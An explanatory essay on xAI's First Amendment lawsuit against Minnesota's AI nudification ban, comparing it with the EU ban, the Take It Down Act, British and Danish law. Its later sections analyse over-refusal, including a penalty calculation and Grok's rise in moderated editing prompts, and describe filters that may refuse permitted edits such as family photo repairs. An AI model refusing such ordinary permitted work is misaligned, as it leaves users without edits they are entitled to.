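xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It accepts that Minnesota probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and distributing nudes of others without consent. But it argues that the law also punishes companies for helping users create a large amount of legal speech, as MPR News (2026) reported. Its lawyers say the law can reach some images that people made with consent, and Fortune (2026) reported their objection that it covers body parts people routinely show in public.

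The state replies that it is regulating a tool, not what people express with it. In its brief, it compares Grok's nudification ability to lock picks used to break into a bookshop, which have nothing to do with the expression in the books. It also argues that xAI can't claim to defend its users' right to make these images, because the company forbids users to make them and has sued some who did. Since xAI wants the court to strike down the whole law before anyone has enforced it, the company must show that the law's unconstitutional applications would be substantial compared with its legitimate ones.

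The argument about tools is the weakest of these, because whether the law applies depends on what the finished picture shows. The last argument is better, although the law does have many legitimate uses, since child sexual abuse material has no First Amendment protection and courts have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent. xAI's best answers are that the law defines "intimate part" broadly and offers no defence to companies with good safeguards. A court could strike down the law for those reasons and still accept a narrower ban on nudification.

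#### What the courts have decided

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July | xAI files its lawsuit |
| 31 July | Judge Donovan Frank refuses a temporary restraining order |
| 4 September | Frank refuses to suspend the law during the lawsuit, and xAI appeals |
| 9 September | Frank refuses to suspend it during the appeal |
| 2 October | The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspends it during the appeal |

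In his September ruling, Frank found that xAI's wait of almost three months to sue suggested it didn't fear irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He didn't decide whether the law is constitutional. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the US Justice Department had taken xAI's side in August.

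The appeals court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider who is likely to win before suspending a law, so the order is a good sign for xAI but not a ruling on free speech. The appeal was still undecided on 4 November, when Kosseff wrote that it may settle what a company must know or intend before a state can hold the company liable for AI images.

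### Laws that act at another point

The Take It Down Act, the American federal law against non-consensual intimate images, applies after someone has published an image. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, which immediately made publishing such images a crime and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

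If Grok posted a nude edit of a woman under her photograph, the act would oblige X to remove it within 48 hours of her complaint, which is long enough for others to save copies. The act wouldn't oblige the maker of a private editing app to refuse the edit, and it doesn't help someone who doesn't know that the picture exists.

British law punishes the user earlier, before the picture is shared. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an intimate fake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody else ever sees it. The offence took effect in February 2026 and reflects the view that making the fake is already a wrong. Ministers also announced an offence of creating or supplying nudification tools, to be added through the Crime and Policing Bill. That offence is closer to the European ban because it is aimed at the makers of these apps.

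Denmark's government took a different approach in 2025, when it proposed giving people a right over realistic digital imitations of their face, body and voice. Sharing such an imitation, sexual or not, would require the person's consent, with exceptions for parody and satire. The protection would last for 50 years after death. The government originally planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, but the terms and timetable may have changed since.

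| Law or proposal | Who is responsible | What triggers it | An adult put in a bikini |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Provider or professional user of the tool | Offering a tool without adequate safeguards, or using one to make the material | Usually not covered |
| Minnesota law (on hold) | Company offering the tool | Letting a user nudify a picture | Possibly covered |
| Take It Down Act | Publisher and platform | Publishing the image, or receiving a valid removal request | Usually not covered |
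| British creation offence | User | Making or requesting the image | Unclear |
| Danish proposal of 2025 | Person who shares the image | Sharing a realistic imitation without consent | Covered |

Only the Danish proposal would cover a fake of the father in handcuffs. Under it, a family could make the honeymoon picture for the living-room wall but would have to consider consent before posting it online.

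### Whether uncertain law makes companies block too much

A company may be fined for wrongly allowing a nude but normally pays nothing for wrongly refusing to restore a portrait. Critics of these laws therefore expect companies to refuse any doubtful request.

A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose an edit earns the company an amount b, has a probability p of breaking the law, and would then lead to a penalty F with probability q. A company that cares only about money will block the edit if

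p × q × F > b

If a company earns one cent from an edit and every violation costs it $500,000, Minnesota's maximum penalty, it should block any edit with more than a 1 in 50 million chance of being illegal. If only one violation in a thousand leads to the penalty, the limit is still 1 in 50,000. No filter can give that much certainty about a photograph of a person at the beach. The calculation also leaves out the edit's value to the user, because the company earns only one cent from it.

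The incentive to filter strictly should be weaker under the European ban, because a provider isn't fined for a single mistake if its safeguards are adequate. But a provider doesn't know which safeguards regulators will consider adequate, and it can lower its risk of a fine by making its filter stricter. Regulators are more likely to learn about the nudes a filter misses than the portraits it refuses, since victims and researchers report the nudes.

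The Take It Down Act has the same imbalance. It protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be legal, but does not similarly protect a platform that leaves up a picture it honestly judged legal.

#### What the evidence shows so far

The only measurement of such a law's effect comes from Minnesota. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) says that xAI disabled nudification for users there, added other restrictions on Grok's image tools, and reported a rise of more than 10% in the moderation of editing prompts from the state. This shows that a state law can, within weeks, change what a model refuses.

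xAI's figure doesn't show that the extra refusals were mistakes, since some may have stopped images that the law forbids. The size of the change is also unclear. If Grok had previously moderated 50 of every 1,000 prompts, a 10% rise would mean five more, whereas a rise of ten percentage points would mean 100 more. xAI supplied the figure while trying to persuade a court that the law was harmful, so it had no reason to make the effect look small.

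xAI had also warned in its complaint that Minnesotans would lose satirical images and "restored or animated family photographs". The law doesn't require that. Repairing a crease across a father's face adds no intimate part to the picture, and a check on the finished image could confirm it. If Grok refused such a repair, xAI had either chosen a crude filter or decided that a better one wasn't worth the cost. The honeymoon picture in swimwear is different, because blocking it may be what the Minnesota law demands. That is a fault in the law's definition, and a more accurate filter wouldn't fix it.

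xAI also didn't withdraw photo editing from Minnesota altogether, as the calculation above would suggest for a $500,000 penalty. It presumably expected the state to pursue few violations, or valued its users there at more than a cent per edit. If xAI lifted its restrictions after the October order, its records would allow a much better test. It could compare refusals in Minnesota before August, while the law was in force and afterwards, and check a sample by hand to see how many were wrong.

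The other evidence is indirect. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, predicted in Fortune that companies would "censor a massive amount to comply" with the state's separate law on election deepfakes. That law carries criminal penalties. It also covers political speech, where it is harder to tell a lie from a joke than it is to tell whether a body is naked or clothed.

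Google may have tightened its swimwear filters in January 2026 because of the Grok scandal. If so, bad publicity can cause over-blocking without a new law. OpenAI's current policies still allow some edits of people who haven't consented, so the prospect of the European ban didn't lead every company to prohibit all such edits.

Most everyday requests on Reddit, such as removing a stranger or sharpening a face, fall well outside the European definition of intimate material. The ban gives companies a reason to be cautious about swimwear, underwear, medical pictures and nudes of invented people, but very little reason to refuse to edit a family portrait. A company that refuses because of the ban is either misreading it or using a filter that can't distinguish family portraits from intimate material.
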